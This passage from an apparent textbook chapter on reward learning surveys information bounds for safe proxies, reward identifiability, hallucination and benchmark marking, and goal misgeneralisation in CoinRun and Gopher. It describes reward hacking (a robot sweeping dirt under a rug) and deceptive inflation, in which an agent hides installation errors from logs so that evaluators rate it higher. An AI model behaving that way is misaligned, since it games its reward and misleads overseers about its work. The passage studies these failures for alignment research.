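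### Putting numbers into the bound

If the safety threshold T is 0.5 and the uninformed value term q is 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.3 bits. The table gives the minimum information for several attainabilities, and for a much smaller q.

| Attainability p | Minimum information, q = 0.01 | Minimum information, q = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.3 kilobytes | 2.4 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 2.4 megabytes |
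| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 2.4 terabytes |

At one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which fits in a small file, but at one in a trillion it is more than anyone could plausibly write down about their preferences. The argument that a flawed objective leads to catastrophe therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for any real system.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far larger, because specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the KL factor reflects how hard it is to find a safe outcome, not how much data it takes to describe one exactly. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, singling one out takes about 10 bits, even if describing it fully would take terabytes. With T = 0.5, the KL factor reaches a terabyte only if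 q is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

Even the small file might be hard to supply, because the bound measures information about preferences, not storage space. The largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments contained 300,000 comparisons. Each choice between two responses reveals at most one bit, so the dataset reveals at most 300,000 bits, about an eighth of 2.3 million. A reward model also starts from a network trained on a vast amount of human writing, which contains further information about what people want, though it's unclear how much.

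The theorem gives a minimum, so meeting it doesn't make a proxy safe. The minimum also depends on the single most attainable outcome. If an agent could bring about even one outcome in almost every environment, 1/p would be close to 1 and the minimum would be only a few bits.

### Can the proxy generalise?

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. But someone who learns that a blackout on Tuesday is bad can infer that a blackout on Wednesday is bad too. Reward models are useful because they generalize in this way.

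Marklund and colleagues offer a partial answer by sorting outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The same bound then holds, using the attainability of clusters instead of individual outcomes. A cluster is at least as easy to attain as any outcome in it, so the minimum cannot rise.

They argue that it may not fall at all. If the environment has no randomness and the outcomes in a cluster are always either all attainable or all unattainable, then clusters are exactly as hard to attain as single outcomes.

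The minimum depends heavily on this assumption. For example, a cluster might contain a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, an agent can attain at least one of them in about 63% of environments, and the minimum falls to about 4 bits. Real environments presumably lie in between. Marklund and colleagues describe their clusters as an extreme case and leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

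The theorem also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. This is questionable because people have spent centuries making good outcomes attainable. For example, a working electricity grid is attainable for an agent because people wanted one and built it.

### Why a less capable agent can be useful

A proxy with too little information to be safe for a very capable agent can still be useful to a weaker one. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and shift probability towards policies with higher proxy reward, using a KL penalty to limit the change. They prove that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within that budget, optimised by some amount, beats the best uninformed policy.

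The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As optimisation begins, the noise cancels out on average, and the true value rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance in true value among the starting policies. For example, if a coin toss chooses between two policies, one of which turns out to be worth 1 and the other 0, the starting value is 0.5. With a multiple of 0.1, the value initially rises by 0.025 per unit of optimisation strength. The theorem excludes the case where all the starting policies turn out equally good, because optimisation could not then improve the value.

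Under the conditions of the information bound, the same proxy would lead to catastrophe if the agent optimised it fully. A proxy negatively correlated with the true reward does harm from the start, so the theorem doesn't show that every weak proxy helps at first. It also doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe or how large the benefit could be.

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, or limiting the agent's capability, for example with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. Both theorems assume the designer fixes the proxy in advance, so they don't show whether updating it would be enough. They also don't directly cover a model trained for a limited time and then used with frozen weights, because it may not be maximising any reward when people use it.

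### Measuring catastrophe against doing nothing

Marklund and colleagues later acknowledged a weakness in the reference values in the information bound. Whether optimising an unrelated reward is catastrophic depends on what a highly capable agent would do with an arbitrary goal. That isn't obvious, and a definition of catastrophe shouldn't depend on it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* therefore uses reference values that don't involve an agent. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it counts as harm. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a history that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, that history comes from the probability distribution that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

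V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

An agent that performs at the baseline value has a degree of 0, and one that loses the whole difference between the baseline value and the orthogonal value has a degree of 1. The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid with one good and one bad location, both placed at random. A person has already moved the state close to the good location and will keep moving it closer if no agent intervenes. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that earns 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, while one that earns 7.7 has done about 1% of the maximum damage on this scale, like a robot that breaks a vase.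 A malicious agent could steer towards the bad location and earn less than 0.

In the computer game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that a player spent years building. A very short program can describe an empty world or one of random blocks, and neither contains the city. These worlds are still much better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological but leave open why short descriptions in ordinary languages should produce bad worlds.

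The definition also uses expected performance, so a certain small loss can count the same as a small chance of losing everything. On the grid, an agent that has a 1% chance of reducing the return to 0 and otherwise changes nothing has an expected return of about 7.7, the same as the agent that always breaks the vase.

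## What human feedback cannot tell the learner

Even unlimited human feedback may not identify the true objective, because two different objectives can produce exactly the same feedback. Evaluators can also miss a rare action, judge only what they happen to see, or give a false answer the same mark as "I don't know".

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Ng and Russell published some of the first algorithms in 2000, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. But a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Comparisons between outputs rule that reward out as soon as people consistently prefer one output to another, but they still don't determine the reward uniquely. As Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences,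 so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the preferences it predicts.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies what remains undetermined about the reward under several kinds of feedback, even with unlimited data. It treats an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

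Potential shaping is harmless in this sense. It replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. It works like a deposit that the robot receives on entering a room and pays back on leaving. Over a whole run the deposits cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the robot can't influence. Potential shaping therefore preserves the best policies in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves them too, although the scale starts to matter once developers add a KL penalty, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

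Other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. For example, the household robot might have to decide whether to climb a staircase, and staying put is worth 0. The true reward is 1 for arriving safely and −9 for falling. A learner might instead infer −1 for arriving and 9 for falling.

| | Training house | New house |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall | 10% | 50% |
| True value of climbing | 0 | −4 |
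| Learned value of climbing | 0 | 4 |

In the training house both rewards give climbing the same average value, so no demonstration there can distinguish them. In the new house the robot should stay put, but climbing the stairs scores higher under the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign an action any average value. The theorem covers demonstrations by people who always act optimally and by people who make random mistakes. It requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward could depend only on the current state and the action, a higher reward for falling could not be offset by a lower reward for arriving safely.

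Comparisons help because a person who compares a clip of a fall with a clip of a safe arrival shows which is worse. If people compare clips of any length and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons determine every reward except those for transitions that can't happen in the training environment. If a stairlift makes falls impossible in the training house, for example, the reward for falling could still be anything.

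Noisy comparisons can reveal more about people's preferences than noiseless ones. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 4 to one person and 0, 3 and 4 to another. Both people rank the outcomes identically, so noiseless comparisons can't tell the two people apart. Yet the first would prefer an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes to the middle one, and the second wouldn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first person picks the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time and the second does so 95% of the time, which reveals how strongly each prefers it. This inference relies on people making mistakes in exactly the pattern the model assumes.

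### Goals or mistakes?

People also make systematic mistakes. An owner who tidies the attic every weekend and never touches the kitchen may care only about the attic, or may want a clean kitchen and keep putting it off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The same weekend tidying is compatible with these pairs:

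- a perfect planner and a reward for tidying the attic
- a planner that always picks the worst action and a penalty for tidying the attic
- a planner that produces this routine whatever the reward, and no preferences at all

A preference for the simplest explanation would favour the absurd pairs in the list. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so a pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A realistic pair has to specify a person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

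Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex. Without relying on that conjecture, they also show that a learner can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

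In practice, a mild assumption rules out the opposite, for instance that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that such an assumption has to come from outside the observations. They infer that people share many of these assumptions from the broad agreement in people's judgements of one another. Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, since the learner must still assume that the answer is sincere and well informed. The Bradley–Terry model also makes an assumption of this kind, by treating every departure from the best choice as random noise. If the owner habitually puts things off, a learner that uses the model will interpret the habit as a preference.

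### One overrated action

Even a reward model that is accurate on nearly all its data can lead to bad behaviour. Developers usually test a reward model on behaviour similar to its training data, while optimisation selects whatever behaviour scores highest.

Suppose the robot can clean, stay on its dock or sweep dirt under the rug. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The data come from a reference policy that cleans 60% of the time and sweeps dirt under the rug once in 10,000 decisions. The reward model scores cleaning and docking correctly but gives sweeping dirt under the rug a 2, because the room looks spotless. Its average error on the data is 0.0003, and its scores correlate at 0.998 with the true reward. If testers drew pairs of decisions at random, the model would misrank only about one pair in 5,000.

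| Policy | Probability of using the rug | Learned return | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Optimised, β = 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Optimised, β = 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.79 | −0.57 | 1.57 |
| Optimised, no penalty | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the robot has the largest regret possible in this example. A strong KL penalty makes the reward model useful, but a weak one barely restrains the robot. The test error is the same in every row, so the developer can't use it to determine which penalty is strong enough.

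A low average error does limit regret if the data cover every action well enough. For an optimiser to prefer a worse action to the best one, the reward model must overrate the worse action, underrate the best one, or both, and these two errors must add up to at least the regret. If the reference policy takes every action with probability at least q, they contribute at least q × regret to the average error. Therefore

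regret ≤ average error / q

In the example, q is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.0003/0.0001 = 3, and the actual regret is 2. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00001. For a language model, where q is the probability of the least likely response, the bound is too large to be useful.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Sweeping dirt under the rug earns a high score partly because the evaluator doesn't look there. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In their model, an evaluator uses these partial observations to form a belief about what probably happened, then compares runs by how good they seem given that belief. Standard RLHF treats what the evaluator believes happened as if the evaluator had seen it, so it learns the apparent return, which is the return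 the evaluator expects given the observations.

In one of their examples, an agent installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation, so an empty log seems worth −1.

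| Action | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide errors. Installing openly would look better only if the evaluator were more than 80% sure that an empty log conceals a failure.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the learned policy with the truly best policy. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. One of the failures, deceptive inflation, occurs when a policy's average overestimation error and apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2 and the apparent return from 1 to 2.5. The definition doesn't require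 the model to intend anything.

Overjustification means a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but also a lower true return, because it gives up too much return to make its good work visible. In another example, an agent installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. Suppose a quiet success is worth 4, a success with a long, tedious log is worth 3, and installation always works. An evaluator who thinks an empty log means success only half the time values the quiet installation at 2, so the agent learns to produce the long log. This removes an underestimate of 2 but lowers the true return from 4 to 3.

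Their main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy. It must therefore have more overestimation (deceptive inflation) or less underestimation (overjustification). The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation, because it fits the same human judgements.

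A learner could in principle correct for the evaluator's limited view if it knew the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the installation tasks. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that version still fitted several rewards.

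In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid errors. If the evaluator thinks that 10% of successful runs hid errors, the learner can infer only the weighted average of the two rewards from the feedback. If that average is 6, both rewards could be 6, or the reward could be 5 for an open success and 15 for one with errors hidden. Even a learner that models the evaluator perfectly could infer the second pair and conclude that hiding errors is best. In the NumPy task, the feedback determines the return of every run up to a constant. Without ambiguity like that in the CUDA task, a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns. But nobody has a full description of what a real evaluator believes after reading a long log.

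Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models, one by Denison and colleagues and one by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence of deceptive behaviour after RLHF with partial observations or evaluators who had limited time. The International AI Safety Report's example of AI systems that became more convincing but no more correct also fits the definition of deceptive inflation if we use the model before training as the reference, because the evaluators' ratings and their overestimates both rose.

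### Why language models guess

A language model hallucinates when it makes a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. Later training, which may include RLHF, adjusts the model's answers. Developers then judge the result with tests that usually mark answers right or wrong.

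For pretraining, they relate generating true statements to an easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are valid ones from the training distribution, and half come at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid statements,

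rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often training text and the model's own text fall above the 1/E threshold.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. It accepts a false statement only if the model generates that statement with probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all false statements, the model must generate false statements at least a tenth of the time. It rejects a valid statement only if the model gives that statement a low probability. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are false when valid statements are scarce. The factor of 2 appears because false and valid statements each make up only half of the test.

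If a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates equal probability, it outputs a wrong date 99.73% of the time. As a classifier it rejects every date, including the right one, so its classification error is 50%. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, which is also 99.73%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches the training text poorly and has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for pretrained models that match their training text well.

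For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a lower bound on the error rate. The bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. This share approximates the chance that the next question will be one the model has never seen, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. However, the theorem subtracts correction terms from the singleton rate, and these are large for small datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 19% with a billion. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem, without prompts or the option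 of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors mainly to a model that represents the task poorly, not to missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the information was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

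### The marking scheme

Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward it for doing so. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both errors and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

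They propose to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. With a penalty of k points, an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is positive only if p exceeds k/(1 + k), so with a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%.)

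Imagine two models that each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always answers | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

The penalty works only if the marker notices the errors. If a wrong answer has a 50% chance of passing as correct, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. If three-quarters of wrong answers pass, a guess gains points on average at any level of confidence. Several of the benchmarks use language models as markers, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, so the evaluator's limited view is a problem here too. Human raters may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people who label data for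 RLHF often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

The argument about marking is weaker as an explanation of why particular models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues show that the benchmarks reward guessing, but they don't train models under different marking schemes to measure the effect. A benchmark score also isn't necessarily a training reward, and may influence a model only through developers' choices about which methods to keep. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, though it still does, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of marking either.

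A penalty also can't fix a model that misjudges its own accuracy. A model that is right half the time but assigns its answers 90% confidence will keep answering and lose an average of 1 point per question. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free* (2026) offers some evidence that models have usable information about their own reliability. It fine-tuned six open models with up to 8 billion parameters to abstain when they gave their own answers low probabilities, without using labels for which answers were correct. It detected no difference between these models and ones trained to abstain with those labels, but it didn't formally test for equivalence and covered only short factual questions in English.

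### Which of these problems more data would cure

More data of the same kind would eventually expose an overrated action, though perhaps very slowly. A sample of 10,000 decisions from the robot's reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no use of the rug, while a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly include it. A response with a probability of one in a trillion would take about a trillion samples to appear. Collecting judgements on what the optimised policy does is much quicker. The unrestrained robot uses the rug every time, so the first new judgement would reveal the mistake, provided the judge lifts the rug. After retraining, the robot may find another overrated action, so developers would have to repeat the process.

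A few demonstrations in a house with steeper stairs could reveal whether the learner has the staircase rewards backwards, but more demonstrations in the training house never would. The learner cannot distinguish people's goals from their mistakes without an assumption about how people plan, no matter how much behaviour it observes or in which houses.

When evaluators see only part of what happened, extra comparisons only help the learner estimate the apparent return more precisely. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing easily collected judgements with some that take more effort and are based on everything that happened, or letting evaluators question the model about what they couldn't see. Questioning the model works only if evaluators can get accurate answers.

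Training on more text reduces hallucinations about arbitrary facts if the text repeats facts that were rare before, but text about new people adds new facts that appear only once. Adding test questions doesn't change the incentive to guess as long as "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. Changing that incentive requires a different marking scheme, which developers can apply to their existing questions.

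## Why a model can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards

A reward function can match the true objective exactly and still leave a model's goal undetermined. Suppose two reward functions agree in every situation that can arise during training. If developers train a model twice from the same random seed, once with each function, both runs receive the same rewards, make the same updates and end with the same weights. If the two functions call for different behaviour in a new situation, the model will fail according to at least one of them. Training for longer can't help, because pursuing either goal earns the same reward during training.

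Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in randomly generated mazes, then gave it mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the mazes where it could get there without crossing the line. In training, a designer who wanted the agent to reach yellow things would have given the same rewards as one who wanted it to reach lines, though only the first would be satisfied with this result.

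Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to make the agent competent in new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the true reward in training but diverge from it later. Even when both conditions hold, whether the agent learns the proxy depends on inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or give reward more often.

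### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

It is hard to define what it means for a model to pursue a goal. For an agent to count as having learned the wrong goal, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, require it to behave like a maximiser of some other reward R′ in both the training and the test environments, and like a maximiser of the true reward only in training. Taken literally, this definition covers every failure in a new environment, even that of an agent that gets stuck in a corner, because R′ could be the all-zero reward, which any behaviour maximises.

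Langosco and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. Under the "agent" explanation, the path comes from pursuing some reward R. Under the "device" explanation, it comes from a fixed rule d that links what the system observes to what it does, without any goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) × prior(d)

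A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low true reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the alternative.

For example, suppose a robot takes ten steps along the only shortest route to a certain square, choosing from four possible moves at each step. If it is equally likely to be heading for any of 100 squares and never takes a wrong step, the probability of this path is 1 in 100. If it picks every move at random, the probability is about 1 in a million.

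Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a walker that headed for where the goal used to be, and 6.7% to one that moved at random unless it happened to meet a memorised route. The researchers generated these walks with hand-written rules, so the test shows that the calculation separates clear cases, but not that it can classify a trained network.

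The definition sets no threshold for "low" reward, and its result depends on which goals and devices the analyst includes and how probable the analyst considers each one beforehand. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments.

Shah and colleagues propose a definition that applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if it can perform the task well after tuning that is brief compared with learning the task from scratch, such as a better prompt or a little extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of performing a task if it performs that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. Under this definition, an agent that heads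 for the coin's old position and couldn't quickly learn to find the new one has a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues could still count its behaviour as goal misgeneralisation.

"Brief" and "well" have no exact meaning here, and Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally, unlike Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-objective.

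### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses *CoinRun*, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and a level lasts at most 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

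Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

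Shah and colleagues found that an agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected visible coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agents missed the coin less often than agents that ignored it would have, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and their agents learned to find it anywhere. Both fixes depend on the designer knowing to vary the coin's position, and a designer who hasn't thought of the difference between "coin" and "right" has no reason to do so.

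Even in this small game, it takes further experiments to tell whether the wrong goal the agent learned was moving right or looking for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network also contains a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy, the part that chooses actions. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, moving right and reaching the wall, so even a critic with the right goal might not produce a policy that pursues it.

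Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without giving any rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm explored 50 of these levels and proposed two possible reward functions, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right". A person then chose between them by looking at two images, which supplied the one bit of information missing from the original rewards. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The algorithm is proprietary and the company behind the paper promotes it, so the claim to have solved the problem needs independent testing.

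### A language model that asks "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each example, the model asked the user for the values of the unknowns and then gave the answer.

Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but with none it still asked a question. When the user asked for the value of 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user responded. The prompt included an explicit instruction to give the answer once all values were known, but the rules "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fit all ten examples equally well.

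In this case, the researchers wrote the examples and knew they were correct. It can be hard to establish that the rewards were correct when a model is trained on human feedback. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions alone, which would be goal misgeneralisation. However, during training OpenAI had told the people who judged its answers to prioritise helpfulness, so they may have rewarded harmful answers, which would be a specification failure. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

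### Why average reward overlooks rare situations

A model can learn the wrong goal even when that goal and the intended one don't agree perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless.

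*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when situations that separate the true goal from the proxy are rare. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C in true return. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β after deployment, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

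Ordinary training aims to maximise average return, but in practice it only gets within some margin ε of the maximum. The first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than β × C in true return. The policy falls within the margin because pursuing the proxy doesn't reduce return in non-distinguishing levels and reduces it by at most 1 in the others, so it lowers the average training return by at most α.

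For example, suppose one training level in 1,000 separates the goals, and training gets within 0.01 of the best average reward. Pursuing the proxy lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, so training may never correct it. If every level after deployment separates the goals and C is 0.9, the same policy loses more than 0.9. The theorem proves only that this can happen. It doesn't model inductive bias, which might favour the true goal.

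Minimax regret training optimises for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary looks for the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy has a regret above 0.9. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε under every distribution of levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level, so a policy within ε of the optimum has a regret of at most ε in each.

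Using regret avoids a problem with training on the levels that give the lowest return. An adversary that minimised return could choose mazes where walls enclose the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so training there wouldn't teach the agent which goal to pursue. The agent's regret there is also zero, so an adversary that maximised regret wouldn't favour such a maze.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Developers must be able to train in situations that separate the goals, and the reward must be correct in those situations. If no available level separates the goals, the adversary has nothing useful to choose. The theorem also assumes a perfect adversary, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the adversary's shortcomings.

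### What the minimax experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three grid worlds. They tried training with no distinguishing levels and with shares ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For ordinary training, they sampled levels from a fixed distribution.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
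|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Randomising 2% of levels worked well in CoinRun, but the table shows that this figure doesn't carry over to every environment.

The researchers tested two adversaries. One stored high-regret levels and replayed them. The other, ACCEL, also made random edits to the stored levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, both prevented goal misgeneralisation when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions did so with a smaller share. ACCEL performed best when it used an exact calculation of the highest possible return in each level. This version was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

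That calculation relied on an algorithm designed for these particular mazes. A more realistic version estimated the highest possible return in a level from the agent's best result so far in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. An agent is unlikely to do well by chance in levels with few chests, so its best result there falls well short of what is possible. The adversary then underestimates the regret in these levels and selects them too rarely.

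Both adversaries also became less effective as distinguishing levels became rarer. If the level generator never produced such levels, the replaying adversary couldn't find any, and ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created them.

### Predicting preferences from training history

If training leaves the goal undetermined, it would help to predict which goal a model will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to do this for small networks in 8-by-8 mazes. Each network learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then learned to reach a second kind of object.

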